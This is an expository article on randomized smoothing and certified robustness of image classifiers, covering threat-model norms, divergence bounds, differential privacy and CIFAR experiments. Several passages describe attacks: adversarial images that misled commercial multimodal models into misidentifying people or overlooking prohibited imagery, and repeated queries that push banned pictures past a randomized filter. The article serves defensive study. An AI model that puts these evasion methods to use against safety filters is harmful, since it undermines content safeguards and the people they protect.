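# Certified accuracy for classifiers that randomize their inputs

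## What is being guaranteed, and for which classifier

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the input slightly. An ordinary model labels many randomly altered copies of an input, and the classifier returns the most common label. Researchers developed the method mainly for image recognition, where a small, deliberate change to the pixels can make a neural network return a wrong label even though a person would notice no difference.

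*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines an *adversarial example* in the usual way, as an image x of class y plus a carefully crafted perturbation δ, usually of limited size, for which the classifier returns some label other than y. Newer models are still vulnerable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used a technique from 2016 to craft perturbations on openly available vision models, and the resulting images misled commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a system mistake one person for another or overlook prohibited imagery, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

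### How large is a small change?

A guarantee has to specify the set of changes it covers, called the *threat model*. This set usually contains every perturbation whose norm is at most some number r. Four norms are common, although the first is not strictly a norm and the literature only treats it as one. For example, if an attacker brightens the first pixel of an image of four grey pixels by 3 steps and darkens the third by 4, the perturbation is δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

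| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 4 |

The choice of norm depends on the attack being considered. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a sticker in a car camera's field of vision. The sticker changes only a few pixels, so its ℓ0 norm is small however much those pixels change. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel slightly, so its ℓ∞ norm is small but its ℓ0 norm is large.

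Most work on randomized smoothing measures perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel brightness rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. Limits do not carry over well from one norm to another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 steps, a common limit in ℓ∞ work, produces an ℓ2 norm of about 12, which a guarantee for ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.0 does not cover. Such a guarantee would not normally cover a rotated or shifted picture either, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

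### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Attacking a defended classifier and counting the labels that stay correct measures its *empirical robustness*, but the result depends on how good the attacks are. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can work. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven, including randomized ones, got much of their apparent strength from features that misled the standard attacks, and better attacks wholly or partly broke all seven. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

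Reports that a defence has been broken are sometimes also mistaken. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes one such report, saying that the attack far exceeded the agreed limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel. In one image, it changed pixels by about 83 steps.

A *certificate* is a proof that a classifier's label is constant on a given set around an input. It holds against every attack within the threat model, including attacks not yet invented. Cohen and colleagues divide certification methods into exact and conservative. An exact method determines whether any perturbation of norm at most r changes the label. A conservative method either proves that none does or gives no certificate, which can happen even when the label is stable. At the time of their paper, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of moderate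 size, which is a large part of the appeal of conservative ones. Randomized smoothing is conservative, so a missing certificate is no evidence that a successful attack exists.

On a given test set, the true share of correct and stable answers lies between an upper bound measured with attacks and a lower bound measured with certificates. A stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed, which would reduce the upper bound, and a sharper proof might cover inputs that the present one misses, which would raise the lower bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to raise the lower bound with a less conservative radius and tighter statistical estimates.

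### Three classifiers built on one network

The *base classifier* f is an ordinary model, usually a neural network, that returns one label for one input. A *randomized transform* alters the input at random before it reaches f. The best-studied transform adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, and the standard deviation σ of that noise is the *noise level*. Another transform randomly masks parts of the image.

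When the transform is applied to the same photograph many times, f will not always return the same label. The *output distribution* is the set of probabilities with which f returns each label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* that it differs from the softmax scores, the confidence values that a network computes for each label on a single input. Each noisy copy contributes one label to the output distribution, however confident the network was about it.

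Suppose the photograph shows a stop sign, and that f labels 90% of its noisy copies "stop sign", 7% "yield sign" and 3% "speed limit". The output distribution is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The probability of the leading label, p_A, is 0.90, that of the runner-up, p_B, is 0.07, and the *margin* between them is 0.83. There are now three different ways to label the photograph:

- The base classifier f labels the clean photograph, with no noise at all.
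- The *single-draw classifier* applies the transform once and returns whatever label results. Here it is wrong one time in ten, and two queries with the same photograph may get different answers. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define a randomized classifier in this way, as a map from inputs to distributions from which one then samples an answer.
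- The *smoothed classifier* g returns the most probable label of the output distribution, also called the majority vote. For this photograph that is "stop sign", every time.

Mathematically, g is deterministic. In practice, nobody can compute a neural network's output distribution exactly, so a program estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and the program may *abstain*, returning no label or no radius, when the sample doesn't provide strong enough evidence.

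The *certified radius* R is the size of perturbation below which g's label is guaranteed not to change. The guarantee does not cover f. Gaussian noise has probability zero of reproducing the original photograph exactly, so one could change f to label that one clean image "speed limit" without affecting the 0.90, the 0.07 or the radius computed from them. This example is contrived, but real networks can have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderately high noise levels, noisy images have almost no overlap with natural ones, and a network can do well on either kind and badly on the other. An engineer who certifies g but deploys f, because one pass through the network takes less computation than hundreds, has no guarantee for the deployed system.

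The guarantee that the label cannot change within the radius does not hold for the single-draw classifier either, because its label can change between two queries on the same input even without an attacker. One can still bound how much an attacker can raise its probability of error.

### From the size of a perturbation to an unchanged label

The argument for g compares noisy copies of the original photograph with noisy copies of the altered one. If the perturbation is small compared with σ, the two sets of copies have nearly the same distribution. A network that receives nearly the same distribution of images has to produce nearly the same label frequencies, whatever it computes inside. The size of the perturbation therefore limits the shift in the output distribution. A *divergence* measures this shift as the difference between two distributions.

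One such measure is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose perturbations up to a certain size can shift the output distribution by at most 0.20 in this distance. Then "stop sign" keeps a probability of at least 0.70, and its nearest rival, "yield sign", can rise to at most 0.27. "Stop sign" stays ahead even in this worst case, so no perturbation of that size flips the majority vote. Pinot and colleagues prove the general rule that a margin of twice the permitted shift keeps the leading label in place.

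The size of the perturbation limits how far the output distribution can shift, and if the margin is large enough compared with that limit, the prediction cannot flip. This argument fails when the perturbation grows too large. If the limit on the shift were 0.45, the output distribution could in principle become (0.45, 0.52, 0.03), and the prediction would change to "yield sign". This network may be much steadier, and perhaps no perturbation of the permitted size could shift its output that far. But the bound has to hold for every network that fits the known facts, so the method does not certify the prediction.

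### A stable label can be a wrong one

None of these steps uses the true label. If the photograph had shown a yield sign, the same three probabilities would have produced the same radius around a wrong prediction.

Cullen and colleagues give an extreme example: a random classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 for every input. Its majority vote never changes, so every image receives a certificate, but the vote is right only 0.1% of the time on a test set with a thousand equally common classes. The certificate can also be conservative. Using only the probability 0.75, the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a certified radius of about 0.67σ, although no perturbation would change the majority vote.

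Researchers therefore report two figures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. *Certified accuracy at radius r* is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r, so a stable wrong answer does not count. In 2019 one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers reached a clean accuracy of 67% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and a certified accuracy of 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. The classifier labelled the 18% of photographs that make up the difference correctly but without a large enough certificate, though some of those labels may well have been stable.

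Certified accuracy needs a test set with known labels. A deployed system has no such labels and no information about whether an incoming image has already been attacked. Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can also receive a certificate, because the radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whichever side of the boundary the image is on. They conclude that current certificates may be "security theater" for users who miss this.

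The warning is fair, but a certificate on an incoming image is more useful than it suggests if one accepts the threat model. Suppose the attacker moved the image by at most r and the image that arrives has a certified radius above r. The original then lies inside the certified region, so g gives both images the same label, and any attack did not change the answer. The certificate does not show that g labeled the original correctly or that the attacker stayed within the limit. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed using their certificates in both settings, to act only on certified predictions and to put a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack on a test set.

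### Where the method came from

Voting over noisy copies of an input began as a heuristic. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, took adversarial versions of a handwritten 0 and sampled 10,000 points from a small cube around each. The network still labelled most of those points 0. The adversarial images were evidently just across a boundary, so a majority vote over the cube could recover the right answer. On handwritten digits, strong attacks that had always succeeded against the plain network succeeded less than 20% of the time against the vote. But when the attacker doubled the size of the perturbation, the success rate rose to as much as 64%.

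*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) puts noise layers inside the network and averages its scores over several passes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the model kept 86% accuracy under an attack that cut an undefended network's accuracy from 92% to below 10%. In both papers, the only evidence for the defence is that particular attacks failed.

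The first guarantees came in 2018. Lecuyer and colleagues derived theirs from differential privacy, which bounds how much a randomized computation's output distribution can change when one record in a database changes. They treated pixels as the records. Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence to obtain larger radii for Gaussian noise. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the largest ℓ2 radius that can be guaranteed under Gaussian noise from the class probabilities alone, and called the technique randomized smoothing.

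## Bounding how much a perturbation can change the output distribution

Every certificate for a smoothed classifier starts by comparing the distribution P of noisy images around the original input x with the distribution Q of noisy images around the altered input x′. The base classifier f receives only a noisy image, with no indication of which distribution it came from, so its label frequencies under P and Q can differ only as much as P and Q do.

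### The data processing inequality

Information theorists call this fact the *data processing inequality*. For total variation distance, the Rényi divergence and many other divergences D,

D(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q),

where f(P) is the output distribution that results when f labels images from P. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart.

To prove the inequality for total variation, let S be any set of labels and let A be the set of all images to which f gives a label in S. Then f returns a label in S exactly when the noisy image lies in A, which happens with probability P(A) for the original input and Q(A) for the altered one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between P and Q over all events, so |P(A) − Q(A)| is at most TV(P, Q). This holds for every S, so the total variation distance between the two output distributions is also at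 most TV(P, Q).

The proof depends on the classifier only through the set A, and the bound holds for every A, so it applies regardless of the network's depth, activation functions or training. Earlier certified defences did depend on such details, which, as Lecuyer and colleagues point out, restricted them to particular architectures and small networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, notes that Gaussian smoothing imposes such a limit, which depends only on σ. This limit requires only that f be measurable, which is true of any network in practical use.

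The attacker may know f completely but must not know the random draws in advance. Otherwise the perturbation could depend on them, and Q would no longer be a shifted copy of P. The classifier may also use random numbers of its own, because *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states the inequality for random maps as well as fixed ones.

What remains is to calculate D(P, Q), which involves only the noise and the perturbation.

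### Total variation under Gaussian noise

Let r be the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Gaussian noise with the same σ on every pixel has no preferred direction, so we can rotate the axes until the perturbation lies along one of them. P and Q are identical along the other axes, so the problem reduces to comparing two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation σ whose centres are r apart.

The curves cross halfway between the centres. The event that separates them best is the set of points where P has the higher density, which is everything on x's side of the crossing. A draw from P falls there with probability Φ(r/(2σ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. A draw from Q falls there with probability 1 − Φ(r/(2σ)). Subtracting gives

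TV(P, Q) = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

If r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, then r/(2σ) = 0.5, Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, and the distance is about 0.38. If the stop-sign photograph had the output distribution (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) at this noise level, no perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the probability of "stop sign" below 0.52. Doubling σ to 1.0 reduces the distance to about 0.20, and halving σ to 0.25 raises the distance to about 0.68.

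Doubling the noise therefore roughly halves the bound on how far a perturbation can shift the output distribution, but it also changes the distribution for the unperturbed input. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 82% as they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

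No bound that holds for every classifier can be smaller than 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. A classifier that assigns different labels to the two sides of the hyperplane where the two Gaussian densities are equal changes its output distribution by exactly this amount.

The formula does not include the number of pixels, but r can depend on it. For example, changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by 8 brightness steps produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 12. At σ = 0.5 the distance is then almost exactly 1, so the bound places practically no limit on the output. Bringing the distance back to 0.38 would require a σ of about 12, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

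Both clouds must also have the same noise level. If σ depended on the input, for example to add less noise to images that are hard to recognise, an attacker could change the noise level as well as the centre of the cloud. In an image of 150,528 values, a 1% difference in σ is enough to produce a total variation distance of about 0.99, because one can almost always tell the two levels apart from the total amount of noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) allows σ to vary, but its certificate requires σ to be constant throughout a ball around the input.

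### Rényi divergence

Total variation compares the probabilities of one event at a time. The Rényi divergence instead averages over the ratio of the two densities. For an order β greater than 1 it is

D_β(P‖Q) = 1/(β − 1) · log ∫ p(z)^β q(z)^(1−β) dz,

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It is zero when the distributions are the same. A higher order gives more weight to regions where p is much larger than q, so the divergence never decreases as β rises. As β approaches 1 it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, familiar from the training of neural networks, and as β goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Unlike total variation it can exceed 1, and in general D_β(P‖Q) differs from D_β(Q‖P).

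For Gaussian noise the integral is easy. Consider a single pixel that the attacker moves by t. The exponent of p^β q^(1−β) is quadratic in z, and completing the square turns the integrand into a Gaussian density, which integrates to 1, multiplied by exp(β(β − 1)t²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β − 1 leaves βt²/(2σ²). Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence adds up over independent coordinates. The squared pixel changes sum to r², so for the whole image

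D_β(P‖Q) = βr²/(2σ²).

This derivation also shows why Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, since the divergence is proportional to the sum of the perturbation's squared coordinates. At r = σ = 0.5 the divergence of order 2 is 1, and doubling σ divides it by four.

Pinot and colleagues' 2021 paper prints 2σ in place of 2σ² in the theorem that gives this value, although their proof arrives at 2σ². Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies r and σ by 255 but doesn't change how much the noise distributions overlap, so the correct expression must stay the same. Rescaling leaves r²/(2σ²) unchanged but makes r²/(2σ) 255 times larger. Using the misprint with σ below 1 would understate the possible shift, by a factor of two at σ = 0.5.

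### Differential privacy

The first certificates used a third measure. A randomized computation M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ is a small probability, not a perturbation. The definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^ε, plus a further δ. For databases, neighbours differ in one record. Lecuyer and colleagues instead treat two images as neighbours when the norm of their difference is within the attacker's limit, and they call this version of the definition PixelDP. Privacy researchers call the data processing inequality the *post-processing property*, meaning that anything computed from a private output is equally private.

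Setting ε to zero leaves a plain difference of probabilities, so (0, δ)-differential privacy is the same as a total variation distance of at most δ. The exact condition for Gaussian noise confirms this. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove that the noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for shifts up to r if and only if

Φ(r/(2σ) − εσ/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/(2σ) − εσ/r) ≤ δ.

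At ε = 0 the left side becomes Φ(r/(2σ)) − Φ(−r/(2σ)), which equals 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. With r = σ, the pairs (0, 0.383), (1, 0.127) and (2, 0.021) all satisfy the condition, so one noise level comes with a whole curve of guarantees. The three measures respond to the noise level as follows when r is 0.5:

| Noise level σ | Total variation | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Smallest δ when ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
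| 0.25 | 0.68 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

PixelDP used an older formula, σ = r√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is sufficient for ε up to 1 but requires much more noise than necessary. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives σ of about 2.54r, whereas about 1.33r satisfies the exact condition. With the same noise and privacy parameters, the exact condition therefore covers perturbations nearly twice as long.

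Cullen and colleagues rank direct worst-case analysis above both differential privacy and the Rényi divergence for certification. That ranking reflects the particular bounds they compared more than any weakness in differential privacy itself. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) use a version of differential privacy defined by a full trade-off curve and recover exactly the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues.

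### One definition for every divergence

In 2021 Pinot and colleagues gave these bounds a common form. A randomized classifier with output distribution m(x) is *(α, ε)-robust* with respect to a divergence D if

D(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ ε whenever the norm of x′ − x is at most α.

Here α bounds the size of the perturbation, and ε bounds how far the output distribution can shift. By the results above, m(x) = f(x + Gaussian noise) is (α, 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1)-robust in total variation and (α, βα²/(2σ²))-robust in the Rényi divergence of order β for ℓ2 perturbations.

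The condition applies at every input, so it doesn't depend on a test set. The 2019 paper used a looser definition, with a third parameter that allowed the shift to exceed ε on a given share of inputs.

A bound in one divergence often implies a bound in another. If D₁ never exceeds some increasing function φ of D₂, then a classifier that is (α, ε)-robust in D₂ is (α, φ(ε))-robust in D₁. The best-known example is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For Gaussian noise, this divergence is r²/(2σ²), so total variation is at most r/(2σ).

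This conversion overestimates the distance. At r = σ it gives 0.50, while the exact value is 0.38. Once r reaches 2σ it gives 1 or more, which is no restriction, although the exact distance at r = 2σ is only 0.68. Pinot and colleagues combine a refinement of Pinsker's inequality with a second bound that always stays below 1, but their result at r = σ is 0.49, only slightly better than 0.50.

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) converts a bound on Rényi divergence into a differential privacy guarantee. If the Rényi divergence D_β is at most βc for every order β above 1, the mechanism is (c + 2√(c · ln(1/δ)), δ)-differentially private. Gaussian noise meets this condition with c = r²/(2σ²). For r = σ and δ = 0.05, the conversion gives ε of about 2.95, while Balle and Wang's exact condition gives about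 1.57. Such conversions are most useful for noise whose exact distance is hard to compute, and there is little reason to accept the looser bound for Gaussian noise.

A bound on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also bounds the total variation distance, but the converse is false. The divergence is infinite if P can produce images that Q cannot, even when the total variation distance is small. This happens with uniform noise, where even a tiny shift of the input leaves a thin strip at the edge of each distribution's support that lies outside the other's.

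### Noise inside the network

The noise need not go into the image. One can split the network into an early part g and a later part h, and add noise to the output of g before passing it to h. The data processing inequality then covers h, but the designer has to establish how far g can spread two nearby images apart. Lecuyer and colleagues measure this with the *sensitivity* of g,

Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

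over all pairs of different inputs. The norm in the denominator is the one that limits the attacker, and the norm in the numerator has to suit the noise: ℓ2 for Gaussian noise and ℓ1 for Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. A perturbation of size r moves the output of g by at most Δr, so the Gaussian formulas hold with Δr in place of r. For noise in the image itself, g does nothing and Δ is 1. With Δ = 3 and r = σ, the total variation bound rises from 0.38 to 0.87.

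For a single linear layer, Δ is a norm of its weight matrix. When the input and output norms are both ℓ2, Δ is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers bounds their combined sensitivity, but this bound quickly becomes far too large, and some common layers have no convenient bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early in the network. They also had to remove a step that standardized each image, because it made the sensitivity depend on the input. Removing it made the undefended networks more accurate.

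Training can reduce the loss by enlarging the weights of g until the noise is small relative to the signal. This raises Δ, so the guarantee no longer holds. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by rescaling or projecting the weights throughout training to keep Δ fixed.

To protect an existing classifier without rebuilding it, they also train a small *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with noise after its first layer, and place it in front of the classifier. The whole classifier then counts as post-processing. They used this method to certify predictions of Inception-v3, a large ImageNet model, after fine-tuning it instead of training it from scratch.

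The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues extends the argument to noise added at any layer and drawn from the *exponential family*, a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and Laplace. The log-density of each distribution is the sum of a parameter vector multiplied by a function t(z), a second function k(z) and a constant. If moving z by Δr changes t and k by only a limited amount, the log-density also changes by a limited amount, which bounds the Rényi divergence. For Laplace noise of scale b, shifting the centre by an ℓ1 distance s changes the log-density by at most s/b everywhere, so the divergence of every order is at most s/b. For Gaussian noise, the change in the log-density has no limit as z grows, because the exponent contains a square. The theorem therefore gives Gaussian noise a separate bound, which is λ(Δr)²/(2σ²) at order λ when every coordinate has the same noise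 level σ.

### No path around the noise

The later part h must receive nothing about the image except the noisy output of g. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) states the same restriction for databases, where post-processing preserves privacy only if it does not use the confidential data again. Many image networks contain *skip connections*, which copy the output of one layer to a later one. A skip connection within g or within h causes no trouble, provided that the sensitivity of g accounts for any within g. One that runs from before the noise to after it gives h a clean copy, and the output of h could then depend on that copy alone. The output distributions for x and x′ could then have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, however much noise the designer adds.

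A classifier can use a second noisy copy of the image if that copy has its own independent noise. Lyu and colleagues show that two copies with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ give the same bound on the change in the output distribution as a single copy with noise level 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). Two copies at σ = 1.0 are thus equivalent to one at about 0.71, and for r = 0.5 the total variation bound is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for one copy at σ = 1.0. The equivalence holds even when the computation on the second copy depends on the result of the first. Their classifier uses the first copy to decide which parts of the image matter and the second to examine those parts.

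Whether a vision transformer's accuracy can be certified depends on where the noise is added. The model cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into a vector with a linear layer, and then applies *attention*, which lets the patches exchange information. Attention has no overall sensitivity bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, so Yan, Huang and colleagues (*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, 2026) add the noise directly after the linear layer. When they moved it behind the first attention block, accuracy on photographs of house numbers stayed at the noise-free level for every σ they chose, because the model had learned during training to overcome the noise. However, this accuracy could not be certified without a sensitivity bound.

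Even when noise is added in the right place, the choice of sensitivity bound can ruin the classifier. With Laplace noise and the ℓ1 bound that PixelDP had used for convolutional networks, Yan and colleagues' transformers did no better than chance at the smallest noise level they tried. The bound greatly overestimated the layer's sensitivity, and rescaling the weights to satisfy it reduced the signal to about 4% of the noise. Limiting the largest singular value instead made the networks trainable, but this bounds sensitivity in ℓ2, and the usual Laplace guarantee needs an ℓ1 bound. Converting the ℓ2 bound to ℓ1 would have required over a hundred times as much noise.

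Applying a known type of guarantee for Laplace noise under an ℓ2 limit to PixelDP closed the gap, because this guarantee does not depend on the number of coordinates. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 it requires a standard deviation of 3.73r, compared with 2.54r for Gaussian noise under the older formula. Balle and Wang's exact condition reduces the Gaussian figure to about 1.33r. A sharper analysis might reduce the Laplace figure too, but under present bounds Gaussian noise clearly needs a smaller standard deviation against ℓ2 perturbations.

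## The guarantee when the classifier answers with one random draw

The single-draw classifier needs only one pass through the network per answer. Its label for the same input can vary between queries, but a bound on how far an attacker can shift the output distribution still limits how often the attacker can make the label wrong.

### Risk with and without an attacker

Let m(x) be the output distribution for an image x, and m(x)_y the probability of its true label y. One draw is wrong with probability 1 − m(x)_y. The *risk* is the average of this probability over the images that the classifier will encounter:

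R = E[1 − m(x)_y].

For the *adversarial risk*, an attacker first replaces every image with the x′ within distance r that the classifier is most likely to get wrong:

R_adv(r) = E[max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of (1 − m(x′)_y)].

The attacker knows the network, the noise level and the true label, but must choose x′ before the classifier draws its noise. Clean accuracy is 1 − R, and a proven lower bound on 1 − R_adv(r) is a *guaranteed expected accuracy*. It averages probabilities, whereas certified accuracy counts images whose label cannot change.

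### Three bounds on the damage

In their 2021 paper Pinot and colleagues prove that if perturbations up to r shift the output distribution by at most ε in total variation, then

R_adv(r) ≤ R + ε.

The proof uses the definition of total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. A wrong label is an event, so replacing x with x′ raises the probability of error by at most ε, whichever x′ the attacker picks. Averaging over images gives the theorem.

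The theorem gives some guarantee whenever clean accuracy exceeds ε, but it is crude for a classifier that rarely errs. At r = σ it allows 38 percentage points of extra error whether the ordinary risk is 20% or 0.1%. A bound on the Rényi divergence of order β leads to a multiplicative version:

R_adv(r) ≤ (e^ε · R)^((β−1)/β).

This bound follows from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the probability of an event under one distribution by a power of its probability under the other, times a factor that depends on the divergence. The bound is informative only if e^ε · R is below 1, and it goes to zero with R. Under Gaussian noise, ε is βr²/(2σ²), and every order β above 1 gives a valid bound. The tightest bound comes from β = (σ/r)√(2 ln(1/R)), provided this exceeds 1, and equals exp(−(√ln(1/R) − r/(σ√2))²).

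Pinot and colleagues also remark that any function limiting how much the probability of an event can grow yields a bound of this type. They call the function convex, but the averaging step requires a concave one. For Gaussian noise, the worst-case analysis behind Cohen and colleagues' certified radius supplies the best such function, and the bound is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) + r/σ). At r = σ the upper bounds on adversarial risk are:

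| Ordinary risk R | Total variation | Rényi, best order | Best bound for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The Rényi bound is tighter than the total variation bound when the ordinary risk is below about 8%. There is no reason to use either with Gaussian noise, but both are useful for noise whose exact worst case is hard to compute.

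The third theorem uses the Shannon entropy H of the output distribution, which is zero if the classifier always returns the same label and ln K if all K labels are equally likely:

R_adv(r) − R ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H(m(x)))].

Here ε can be the Kullback-Leibler bound, r²/(2σ²). An attack can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the labels drawn for x and x′ differ, so the proof bounds the probability that two independent draws differ. This bound is loose because two draws can differ even without an attack. The stop-sign distribution has an entropy of 0.39, so even at r = 0 the bound on extra error is 0.32, although the true increase is zero. The bound is informative mainly when the network is almost always consistent and the perturbation is short. With zero entropy and r = σ/2, it is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for total variation, but above about r = 0.96σ total variation gives a better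 bound at any entropy.

### The CIFAR experiments

Pinot and colleagues applied these bounds to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in a hundred classes. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, which have 28 layers and ten times the standard width, for 200 epochs, and added Gaussian noise to the images in both training and testing. They classified each test image once, with a single draw of noise. One draw gives little information about an individual image, but the average accuracy over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points.

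The risk has to be measured on fresh test images. The same paper bounds the gap between training and true risk, but the bound contains √(NK/n), where n is the number of training images, K the number of classes, and N the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the training images. If no two images are close enough to share a ball, N equals n, and with ten classes the term is above 3. The bound is then useless, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

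On CIFAR-10, the networks reached a clean accuracy above 0.82 and a guaranteed expected accuracy of 0.45 against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5. The total variation bound alone gives nearly the same guarantee. Pinot and colleagues' 2019 paper reports a clean accuracy of 0.824 at σ = 0.5 with the same architecture, and subtracting the total variation distance of 0.383 leaves 0.44. The difference from 0.45 may be due to rounding or a slightly more accurate network. It could also come from the misprint of 2σ for 2σ², which recurs in the entropy bound of the experimental section. With the correct exponent, that bound is no better than total variation at r = σ. The best bound for Gaussian noise would have raised the guarantee to about 0.47. Pinot and colleagues considered their guarantees insufficient for perturbations above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100.

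These sizes are on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2021 paper defines images on this scale, as Pinot and colleagues did in 2019, but does not repeat the definition in its experimental section. The distance from black to white is 2 on this scale and 1 on the 0–1 scale of most work on randomized smoothing, so a perturbation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, and σ = 0.5 also becomes 0.25. The published certified accuracies to compare with the 0.45 are therefore those at radius 0.25.

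The majority vote's certified accuracy and the single-draw classifier's guaranteed expected accuracy measure different things. Suppose a network labels noisy copies of each image correctly with probability 0.82. The majority vote is then right on every image, and Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies each one out to about 0.92σ. At r = 0.9σ, certified accuracy is 100%, while the total variation theorem guarantees the single-draw classifier an expected accuracy of only 47%. At r = σ, certified accuracy falls to zero, while the single-draw guarantee falls only to 44%.

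### Repeated queries

A guaranteed expected accuracy of 0.45 is an average over draws, so it doesn't guarantee any individual answer. An attacker who can submit the same image again gets a new draw each time. If one answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one error in ten independent answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and after 22 queries it exceeds 90%, even though the attacker hasn't changed the image. If a perturbation raised the probability of error to 0.48, the total variation limit for the stop-sign photograph at r = σ, three queries would produce at least one error 86% of the time.

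In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the *nag factor*, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. It matters when an attacker can easily repeat queries and needs only one success, as when someone tries to get a prohibited picture past a filter. If a system sorts many unrelated photographs once each, the nag factor matters less because the harm depends on the average number of errors.

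Voting reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a program only estimates the majority vote. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided them into groups, and took one majority vote in each group. Even with 100 copies per vote, the share of images classified correctly on every attempt fell as attempts increased. When they reused the same noise samples for every query, repeating the attack did not help. Fixed noise helps on average but not for every image, since an unlucky sample gives the same wrong answer every time.

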